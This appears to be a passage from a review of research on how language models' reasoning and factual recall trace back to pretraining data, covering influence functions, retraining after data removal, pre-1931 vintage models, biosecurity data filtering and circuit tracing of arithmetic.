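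Ruis and colleagues used control questions to test whether the slope questions had similar scores only because they look alike. The controls resemble the real questions but need no reasoning. One tells the model that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the slope questions. The model's answer to this control also stated the rule about dividing the change in y by the change in x. If the slope questions had similar scores merely because some documents help a model write out that rule, the control should have had similar scores too.

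Layout has some effect on the correlations. Two slope questions with the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one answer had fewer line breaks. Two control questions, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38 even though neither required reasoning. So for each kind of question, Ruis and colleagues took the highest correlation with any question outside the reasoning set and counted how many pairs of the same kind exceeded it.

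| Kind of question | Model | Pairs above the control level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion parameters | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation between linear equations. The larger model also solved these equations less reliably than slopes. The evidence of shared sources is therefore strong for slopes, weaker for two-step sums, and very limited for equations.

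### What the top documents contain

Documents that give the slope formula in code or equations, such as the JavaScript function, also appeared in the top 100 of 5 million for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Ruis and colleagues found 20 such documents by hand. Similarly, a page of solved exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

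The documents at the top of the list are not just formulas, though. Ruis and colleagues had a more capable model label how each of the top 500 documents was related to its question. For slope questions in the smaller model, the most common label was "other types of maths". The second most common was similar arithmetic on similar numbers, which appeared about three times as often as mathematics that calculates the slope between two points.

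The patchwork account also predicts that the top documents will contain worked examples with similar numbers. For two-step sums, the labels count against this account, since the top documents more often contained the same operations on much larger or smaller numbers. The labels are therefore evidence that the model doesn't retrieve whole answers, but they don't show whether it has one general procedure or many partial rules.

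The role of code is also unclear. Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were 50 to 62 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the pretraining data. Other code was about twice as common as expected. But code was overrepresented both among the most harmful documents and among the top documents for control questions that need no reasoning. Code clearly affects how a model writes this kind of answer, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that it teaches the model to calculate.

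For the same slope questions, the scores in the two models had an average correlation of only 0.03, though Cohere had trained both on the same data. Either the models learned from different documents or the scores contain a lot of noise. Either way, a list of one model's sources can't be treated as a list of the documents that teach slopes in general.

### Looking for the answers

Ruis and colleagues next searched the top 500 documents for the answers, using keywords, a language model and their own reading. They found answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, probably because the larger model's questions were more obscure. The common name of a housefly larva appeared in the sixth-ranked document for that question, a pest-control company's page about maggots. Some answers were in other languages, such as the height of Everest, which appeared in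 a Portuguese news item about a young climber.

For reasoning questions, the researchers also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents. Even so, they found answers to only two questions for the smaller model, which they report as 7.4%, and to none for the larger model.

Ruis and colleagues searched part of the documents outside the top 500 and found answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so these answers were not simply missing from the sample. For example, a document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for a question that needed that step. The answer was in the model's training data, but the document had comparatively little influence. This is some of the best evidence in the study against retrieval, but it doesn't extend to the other tasks. The search found answers to only three steps for slopes and equations combined, so the absence of such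 answers from the top 500 may only mean that the sample contained very few of them.

Reasoning answers also depended less on individual documents. At almost any point in the ranking, the total influence per nat was lower for reasoning than for most facts, and it varied less between questions. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies on particular documents for each fact, which a random sample may or may not include, whereas for reasoning it draws on a more general set of documents.

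One finding goes against expectation. If reasoning draws on a broader set of documents, its influence should be spread more evenly over the ranking, but in the larger model it was more concentrated at the top. The scores of the top 500 documents roughly followed

score = constant × rank⁻ᵃ

where a larger a means more concentration. For questions the larger model answered correctly, a averaged 0.36 for reasoning and 0.32 for facts. By this formula, the 500th document has 11% of the top document's score for reasoning and 14% for facts, so the gap is small.

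Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over the many documents that contain it. The result could also be noise, since the top document for the slope question with the steepest decline was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse over Kiribati. If the first explanation is right, concentration is a poor test of retrieval, because influence would be spread out even for well-remembered facts.

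### Could the decisive documents be rare?

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge the main rival explanation, which is that the models may retrieve their reasoning from documents so rare that the sample missed them. In that case, the rankings would cover only documents that matter little.

If Cohere's pretraining data were as large as Olmo 3's, the sample would include about one document in 2,400. It would almost certainly include a text that occurs 10,000 times, but would have about a 0.4% chance of including one that occurs ten times. The height of Everest presumably appears thousands of times, while a good explanation of some procedure might appear only about ten times.

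They give three reasons to doubt this explanation. The top documents are clearly relevant, and many of the answers appeared in the sample without being influential. The correlations between questions of the same type are highly significant. The control questions mostly don't show the same pattern. They also think a model is unlikely to depend on rare texts to subtract and multiply small numbers.

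The correlations and controls don't fully answer the objection, because they also cover only the sampled documents. The point about small numbers is stronger, since sums like 7 − 4 = 3 are common on the web. Rare documents also couldn't supply whole answers to all the possible slope problems, since there are about 96 million even with coordinates limited to 1 through 99. But rare documents could still supply the method, if a few unusually clear pages taught the model most of what it knows about slopes. Ruis and colleagues would then be wrong about how many documents matter but still right that the model learned a procedure.

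The range of tasks is a bigger limitation. All three are short exercises in school mathematics, and the one with the most convincing result uses a one-line formula. Reasoning in biology usually mixes procedures with facts. Predicting how an antibiotic will affect a population of bacteria, for example, requires the logic of natural selection and some knowledge of how resistance arises. The housefly question is biological, but its answer is only a name. The study also leaves out the attention layers and the fine-tuning data, and Ruis and colleagues do not deny that models sometimes retrieve answers that occur often enough in training.

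### Facts from text that does not state them

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes a search for the sources of 5,415 facts. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". The researchers searched the model's entire pretraining collection rather than a sample, so no source was left out of the search.

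They judged each search method by whether any of its top ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more update on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar (gradients) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
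| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |

Word matching was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on the passages it found changed the model less than half as much. An update on a Wikipedia sentence already known to state the fact also had less effect, raising the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence TrackStar picked.

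TrackStar has an advantage in this test because its scores estimate roughly the effect of one extra update. Direct statements of a fact may have a weak effect because a model that already knows the fact well has little to learn from another statement of it. The researchers suspect this is true of the most frequent facts. Like influence scores in general, the test can miss the documents that originally taught the model the fact.

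Still, many of the passages that don't state the fact look like real sources. When the model completed a sentence about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which Dutch is a sensible guess. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, which was Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California who is also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast announcement that came up for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

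For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. So a correct answer to a factual question can be a guess based on a pattern that runs through many documents, such as which names are common in which countries, rather than a recalled fact.

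This weakens the contrast that Ruis and colleagues draw but doesn't remove it. It may also matter less for better models, because the passages TrackStar picked stated the fact more often as the models got larger and trained for longer.

### Counting phrases instead of gradients

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) approaches the same contrast without influence functions. It compares a language model with a program that only copies frequencies, much like the fully memorised model that Izzo describes. When a context never occurs in the data, the program drops words from its start until what remains does occur:

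p(next token) = count(longest matching context followed by that token) / count(longest matching context)

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), which reuses the measure, describes "distributional memorisation" as the rank correlation between these probabilities and the language model's own. A high value means that the model tends to assign higher probabilities where a copying program would. A second version of the measure uses counts adapted to each task.

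The researchers applied both versions to Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, on trivia questions, translation, exam questions and school word problems. Both versions showed a strong memorisation effect on trivia. Larger models produced more phrases that don't occur in the pretraining data, and the researchers attribute these models' better performance to generalisation rather than memorisation.

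Counting phrases can also miss retrieval. A model can put a retrieved idea in new words, and any answer to a slope problem with unfamiliar coordinates will contain new phrases, even if the model pieced it together from stored sums. But counting phrases doesn't rely on the approximations behind influence scores, so it is useful that both methods link facts closely to particular training text.

### Social and scientific reasoning in Olmo 3

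Ruis and colleagues couldn't release Cohere's training data. Olmo 3's data are public, and Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used them in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* to trace reasoning outside mathematics. They considered single-document scores too noisy to show which parts of the data support which abilities, so they averaged scores within classes of documents. An existing system sorts web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 classes, such as science tutorials or news articles about sport. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each class, about 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar. Averaging 10,000 scores shrinks the error about a hundredfold if the errors are independent.

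They did this for four tests. Matlin and colleagues treat two of them as tests of reasoning. SocialIQA asks about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, some on biology. The other two, which they treat as tests of knowledge, are the social science and the science and technology sections of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

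SocialIQA's scores across the 576 classes correlated at most 0.22 with those of any other test, while the other three tests' scores correlated with one another at between 0.53 and 0.86. Writing about literature and social life helped on SocialIQA but hurt on the other tests, where technical documentation helped most.

In the other three tests, scientific reasoning had much the same sources as scientific knowledge, and even social science knowledge had sources closer to those of science than to those of social reasoning. At this level of detail, the main divide is between everyday social situations and expository writing. This doesn't contradict Ruis and colleagues, because a class like science documentation contains both facts and procedures, and averaging over the class hides which of them helped. Many ARC-Challenge questions also depend on knowing a scientific fact, so the test isolates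 reasoning poorly.

There are some signs that pretraining documents influence reasoning and knowledge differently. The contrast between social and scientific sources was sharper on the two reasoning tests than on the two knowledge tests. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), an account of the project by Olmo's developer, Ai2, reports that writing rich in dialogue influenced both reasoning tests more than either knowledge test.

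But the strongest single class for SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, with an average 16 standard deviations above the mean for all classes. This surprising result could mean that the labels don't capture what those documents have in common.

Matlin and colleagues checked the scores with machine unlearning, which is further training meant to undo what a model learned from chosen documents. For each topic, they made Olmo 3 unlearn either the highest-scoring documents or random documents from the same topic, and compared the loss of accuracy. On SocialIQA, unlearning the high-scoring documents clearly lowered accuracy more. The difference was weak for the science section of MMLU and not significant for the social science section. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents typically lowered accuracy slightly more. The check therefore supports the scores for social reasoning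 but not for scientific reasoning.

Unlearning was also selective in two other open models trained on different data, but different classes mattered. The map for Olmo 3 therefore describes that model and its data rather than social reasoning in general.

An earlier study, *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024), used unlearning on a larger scale. The researchers made Llama 2 7B unlearn whole collections of text, one at a time, to see which abilities declined. Drawing inferences from a text depended on a wide range of collections, including code, algorithms, mathematics and common-sense material. This is consistent with the prominence of code in Ruis and colleagues' scores, and it extends the evidence beyond arithmetic.

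Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for never having trained on a document. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", points out that what a model learned from a set of documents can persist as a general ability, such as reasoning, after the model stops reproducing them. That makes the failed check on ARC-Challenge hard to interpret. The high-scoring documents may have contributed nothing special to Olmo 3's scientific reasoning, or the model may have learned something from them that unlearning could not remove.

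## What happens when documents are removed and the model is retrained

Removing documents from the collection and retraining from scratch is a cleaner test than unlearning, which starts from a model that has already trained on them. Unlike an influence score, the result doesn't depend on an approximation of the curvature. The test also covers all of training, so it can reveal the effect of documents that mattered only early on, which influence scores tend to miss.

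### What a removal can show

Measuring the effect of removing documents requires two training runs that are otherwise identical. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes the strictest case, in which pairs of pretraining runs were identical to the last bit at update 199 and then differed in one row of one batch. No one could repeat this comparison for every document in a large collection, so researchers remove documents in groups.

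Removing a large group of documents changes more than the researchers intend. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues removed every document that linked the key terms of some factual questions, which came to 30% of the pretraining data. A model trained on the remainder may do worse just because it has less text, or text on different subjects. The best remedy is to train another model with the same amount of text removed at random, and measure how much worse the first model does than the second.

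Redundancy among documents makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 pages teach the slope formula and a model needs any 50 of them to learn it (the figures are invented). The retrained model would still learn the formula if 900 pages were removed, but not if 960 were, because only 40 would remain. So a drop in accuracy shows that the removed documents mattered, but if there is no drop, the remaining documents may have been enough.

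Researchers can remove every document that contains the thing to be learned (the direct evidence) and retrain the model. If the model still learns it, it must have learned it from indirect evidence, which is text that helps the model learn it without containing it.

### Grammar without its examples

Grammar suits removal experiments because software can find most of the sentences that contain a given construction. In 2024, Patil and colleagues removed one construction at a time from a collection of Wikipedia sentences and trained models on the rest. The models generally lost only a little accuracy on the missing construction. That year, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", where "a" oddly goes with a plural. Their models still learned something about the pattern, apparently from more common phrases such as "a few days".

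Patil's group showed that indirect evidence must exist but did not identify it, and Misra and Mahowald could test only the sources they had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for this evidence with influence functions and checked their findings by retraining. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied the same 15 constructions as Patil's group.

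The tests were pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability:

margin = log p(grammatical sentence) − log p(ungrammatical sentence)

A right-or-wrong score has no useful gradient, so for the influence calculation Dai and colleagues replaced it with a smooth one:

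loss on the pair = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)) )

This loss gives more weight to pairs with small margins. A pair with a margin of 0 gets a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, while a pair with a margin of 3 gets about 0.05.

For each construction, Dai and colleagues ranked all the training sentences by influence, then used hand-written rules to exclude from the ranking those that contained the construction. They removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the collection, from the training data and retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order. For comparison, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. They tested the models on sentence pairs that they had not used in the ranking.

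Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 constructions in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table shows five of the constructions, with accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Grammatical and ungrammatical example | After random removal | After removing indirect evidence |
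|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey hasn't / haven't criticized Donald | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Carl cures those / that horses | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself | 62.1% | 33.6% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 50.7% | 6.3% |

The largest drops are hard to interpret. A model that had simply lost a construction would guess and score around 50%, but a score of 6.3% means that it almost always preferred the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues removed the sentences that pushed the model towards the right answer, so the remaining ones may have pushed it towards the wrong one. They acknowledge that for constructions the models had barely learned, the removal may only have shifted preferences about the test sentences, which were rather uniform. The smaller drops of 3 to 9 points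 on well-learned constructions are more convincing.

Each construction's indirect evidence also helped the model mainly with that construction. Removing it lowered the model's score on the construction by a median of 11.4 points compared with the full model, whereas removing another construction's evidence lowered the score by a median of 0.3 points. The effect on other constructions was larger when they were related. For example, "those horses" and "those gray books" follow almost the same rule, and removing the evidence for either lowered the score on the other by about 8 points.

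One influential sentence that helped with the "actresses" pair was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It has a plural subject, a reflexive that agrees with it and a distracting singular name in between, but no relative clause. Across the 11 constructions where a comparison was possible, the indirect evidence met the construction's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. Shared words mattered much less, since accuracy usually fell by far less when Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the test pairs.

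Some of this evidence is hardly indirect, though. The sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counted as indirect evidence for "those horses" only because the filter's list of nouns didn't include "products". Here the model has generalised to new words but not to a new structure.

For five constructions, the collection had enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of them instead, which did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. On sentences like "Most cashiers are disliked", accuracy was 84.0% after removing direct examples and 80.8% after removing indirect ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, and because many direct examples remained in the collection. Still, across the 15 constructions, direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most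 influential sentences of any kind.

It's less clear how far these results carry over to large models. Each of the five models performed best after 14 to 17 passes over the same sentences, so it had many chances to learn from each one. In a single pass over trillions of tokens, any 60,000 sentences would probably matter less, because the model could learn the same thing from thousands of others. Even at this small scale, Dai and colleagues had to train 270 models with text removed. They cite work by Khaddaj and colleagues in which training data affected small and large models in similar ways, which is some reason to expect that the same kinds of sentence would help large models.

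### Why some facts survive

Sindlinger and colleagues found that models still learned most of the tested facts when trained without direct evidence for them. This is more surprising than learning a grammar rule without some of the sentences that show it, because many other sentences show the same rule. Learning what the gene PAX6 does would seem to require a statement connecting it to eyes.

Nadkarni and colleagues describe a way to test whether particular documents taught a model a fact, without training a model from scratch. The method requires copies of the model saved during pretraining. The researchers choose facts that the model knows at one saved copy, then search the text it has trained on since the previous copy for relevant documents. For the capital of France, these might be documents that name both France and Paris. The researchers edit or replace those documents, go back to the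 earlier copy and repeat that stretch of training. The method has a weakness if the model had partly learned the fact before that stretch began.

Nadkarni and colleagues looked for documents that named both parts of a fact, and used search methods to find documents relevant to exam questions. The results fit earlier evidence that models learn facts from text that names both parts. But the documents found by these methods did not fully explain the model's correct answers. Either the methods missed documents that mattered, or the model could work out some answers from text that doesn't look relevant.

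Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used increasingly strict methods to remove facts from training data. They removed 500 facts from a Persian web collection of 60.5 billion tokens, then used the collection to continue training a model pretrained on English. They also mixed in about 8 billion tokens of the earlier training data to preserve what the model had learned in English. One of the facts was that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. The mildest removal deleted every sentence that named both Einstein and Princeton. This took out only 0.6% of the Persian tokens and left sentences that could still reveal the fact, such as ones that refer to Einstein as "he" or mention his American colleagues. The strictest removal deleted every sentence that named Einstein.

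With every mention gone, a correct answer in Persian should come from what the model learned in English, but it could also be a good guess. Oji and colleagues tested each fact by having the model choose among five answers. When the wrong answers came from random facts of the same type, a model could often guess correctly by picking the Iranian city for someone with a Persian name. When all five were Iranian cities, the name no longer gave away the answer, and accuracy was much lower. With the strictest removal and these harder choices, a large majority of the facts the model could recall in English were unavailable to it in Persian.

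A retrained model can still predict a fact after a document containing it is removed, either because other text about the same subject remains or because the answer is easy to guess. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) sorts facts learned from a single article by whether a model retrained without that article still predicts them correctly. It calls the facts the retrained model gets right "inferred facts" and those it gets wrong "unique facts". The model may infer a fact from general knowledge or from the most similar article left in the collection.

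### A model without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed information much more broadly. They kept all the documents but replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same label throughout a document but got an unrelated one in the next. A model could therefore follow who did what within a document, but couldn't connect documents about the same person. They left numbers and dates in place.

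They trained pairs of models ranging from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text, then fine-tuned both on each test. The table shows accuracy for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Test | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (LAMA), from memory | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| Questions about Wikipedia (SQuAD), from memory | 27.5% | 1.9% |
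| Simple facts, with a passage to read | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| Questions about Wikipedia, with a passage to read | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions that take several steps (StrategyQA) | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 75.0% | 80.7% |

Recall almost disappeared, while reading and reasoning improved a little. This separates facts from procedures about as cleanly as any removal has, but the first two rows exaggerate the separation because Cohen and colleagues anonymise the test questions as well as the training text. A model asked where PERSON1 was born can hardly name the town, even if it has stored the fact. The model may have stored more facts than its scores reflect, because the anonymising software missed 10% to 13% of the names and because a description like "the 44th President" can identify somebody without a name.

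The lower rows don't have this problem. The anonymised model didn't need to know about particular people or places to learn how to draw a conclusion from a passage. But its training documents were otherwise the same, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them taught it to do this.

### Biology with a part missing

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing a whole subject from the pretraining data would keep a model ignorant of it without harming the model's other abilities. The subject was biology that might help somebody build a weapon. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

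O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter was crude. It removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 papers on hazardous topics. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Much of that was presumably harmless biology. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the final stage to keep documents that only looked suspicious, and removed about 5% there. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so filtering didn't reduce the amount of training.

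O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without containing any. The unfiltered model scored about 50%. Guessing among the four answers scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it gave to each.

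The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and worse than the unfiltered model on the cleaned multiple-choice questions. Their general abilities, which O'Brien and colleagues take to include high-school and college biology, changed only slightly. O'Brien and colleagues report no overall loss outside biology, but the filtered models may have become slightly worse at ordinary biology.

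The filtered models had plenty of biology left from which to rebuild the missing knowledge, but they still scored no better than chance on the harder test. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over as many as 10,000 updates. The filtered models resisted relearning the material far better than models that had only had safety training after pretraining, which other researchers have typically undone within a few hundred updates. A little fine-tuning should have brought the knowledge out if it had been nearly in place.

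However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could still read and use technical biology. The filter seems to have removed facts and left general skills, much as anonymising the text did.

This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks, because WMDP-Bio mostly tests facts that had to be discovered in a laboratory and can't be derived from principles. A fair test of whether models can rebuild removed knowledge would use questions whose answers follow from textbook biology. These models were also small and had no training in step-by-step reasoning, so a stronger model might work out more of what was removed.

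Part of the multiple-choice score may not reflect knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on hazardous papers rewritten to be wrong. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although the researchers had expected the scores to fall further. They suspect that any text that resembles writing on the subject helps a model guess better.

### Models that stop in 1930

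No filter catches every relevant document, and the web often has copies or paraphrases of the ones it removes. A more drastic approach is to train only on text from before a chosen date, which leaves out later subjects entirely. Researchers call models trained this way vintage models.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on present-day web text, using the same architecture and amount of training compute.

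Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. When Levine and colleagues left out questions that would make no sense to somebody in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. The two models did similarly well at basic language understanding and working with numbers, so neither skill seems to depend on anything found only on the web.

Missing subjects explain only part of the remaining gap. Talkie's training text all came from scans, and scanning software introduces errors that the twin's text didn't have. In a separate experiment, models trained on scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%.

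Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models of various sizes could write Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. They gave each model a few Python functions as examples and then a new function to write, with 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, though the share they solved rose slowly with model size. Every correct answer from a vintage model was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

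The best of them concerned a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, which comes down to

new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

The letter "y" is at position 24, counting from 0, so it moves to 29 mod 26 = 3, which is "d". The model had to write the function that decodes the message, and it produced the same line with a minus sign:

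old position = (new position − 5) mod 26

For "d", this gives −2 mod 26 = 24, which is "y" again. Levine and colleagues think the answer "suggests an understanding of inverse functions".

That may be right, but one example is weak evidence. The answer differs from the text in the prompt by a single character, and a model that copied the encoding function with small random changes might produce the minus sign at least once in 100 attempts. Undoing a shift is also a very old idea, and ciphers of this kind were in print long before 1930. The model can't have learned the notation from period text, so at most it applied an old procedure in a new language that it had to pick up from the prompt. This is modest compared with what current models do on new problems, but it's much clearer here what the training text left out.

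Training a model only on old text gives clearer evidence, though it is not certain, because later text can get in through library records with the wrong date or new introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few pages of code could have got in the same way, though a model that had learned much from them would presumably write better programs than talkie does.

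### Earlier cutoffs

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to prevent leaks, removing library stamps, catalogue numbers and other modern additions from their texts. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters. Its training collection contains 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books. Because the collection was so small, they trained the model on it about two and a half times.

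To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues gave models one-sentence descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how badly each model predicted them:

surprise in bits per byte = loss on the description / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The loss here is the total over the description, in nats. The vintage models had higher loss on events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's loss stayed comparatively flat. Levine and colleagues had found the same rise for talkie, with the steepest increase for events in the 1950s and 1960s. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a vintage model of classical Chinese, points out that this test needs a control model, since descriptions of recent events might be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the cutoff.

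Luo and colleagues also compared several vintage models on school science questions (the two ARC tests) and on choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag). Random guessing would get about 25% of the answers right on each test.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
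| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The first four rows can't show whether newer scientific knowledge improved the scores, because the models with later cutoffs are also larger. The comparison of talkie with GPT-2 XL is more informative. Talkie was trained on no modern science textbooks, yet it does better on both science tests than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model trained on recent web text. Much of school science was known by 1930, including natural selection, which Darwin published in 1859. Talkie's training data lacks later discoveries, such as the structure of DNA.

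Nobody has yet used a vintage model to test reasoning in biology directly. One could explain antibiotic resistance to talkie in the prompt, in terms a reader in 1930 would understand, and ask what will happen to a population of bacteria. Penicillin wasn't in medical use until the 1940s, so a good answer would have to come from the general principle, unless later text had leaked into the training data.

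A cutoff also controls style less than one might expect. In an outside test, *Chronologic* (2026), talkie was only modestly good at writing in the style of a particular decade, and its imitations of the 19th century tended to sound too modern. One likely reason is that more of its training text comes from the later decades. Post-training may also make its style more modern. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers during post-training, and the 7-billion-parameter version then answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building every training response from words in a single old document, plus a short list of function words.

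### Removing less than a document

Using a cutoff date removes far more text than is needed to study one behaviour, but removing particular documents often has too little effect. In the clearest example, Coalson and colleagues (2025) deleted the 10% of documents most linked to toxic language, which reduced toxic language by at most 10%. Deleting half of all documents reduced it more, but according to Matlin and colleagues, this also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 21%.

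One possible reason is redundancy, since toxic language is common on the web. The other is that a whole document may be the wrong unit to remove. Coalson and colleagues found that a document could score highly because of a toxic passage, function words it shared with the query, or a single odd token in a harmless text. Deleting such a document also removes hundreds of useful words, and some of the deleted documents contained nothing toxic.

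They had much more success working with tokens. They first subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, which cancelled out the function words, and then looked for places where high-scoring tokens clustered together. Penalising those clusters, which made up about 2% of all tokens, during pretraining produced the four- to tenfold drop in toxicity. The method worked in models with up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

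The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a penalty pushes a model away from a passage, whereas deletion only keeps the model from seeing it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty rather than the smaller unit. Separating the two effects would require deleting the same clusters and leaving the rest of each document in place.

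## Where skills and memories sit in the trained network

Retraining a model without some documents can show that it needed them, but not how it uses what it learned. To find out whether the model memorised the correct answer to a sum or calculated it, researchers have to examine the network while it works on the sum. They have evidence of a skill if one part of the network does the same job in texts that have little else in common, and of memorisation if each text depends on parameters that hardly matter for any other text.

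### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron (one unit of a layer) often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret directly. The researchers therefore used a "replacement model", a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces the layers that process each token separately with a component trained to give nearly the same output using 30 million "features". A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9.

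Lindsey and colleagues then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt. The replacement model only approximates Claude, so they checked the main results by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other handles only the last digits, and its feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

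The model adds partly from memory, because it has stored the addition table for single digits. But that table covers only 100 pairs of digits, and the model uses the same few pieces for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

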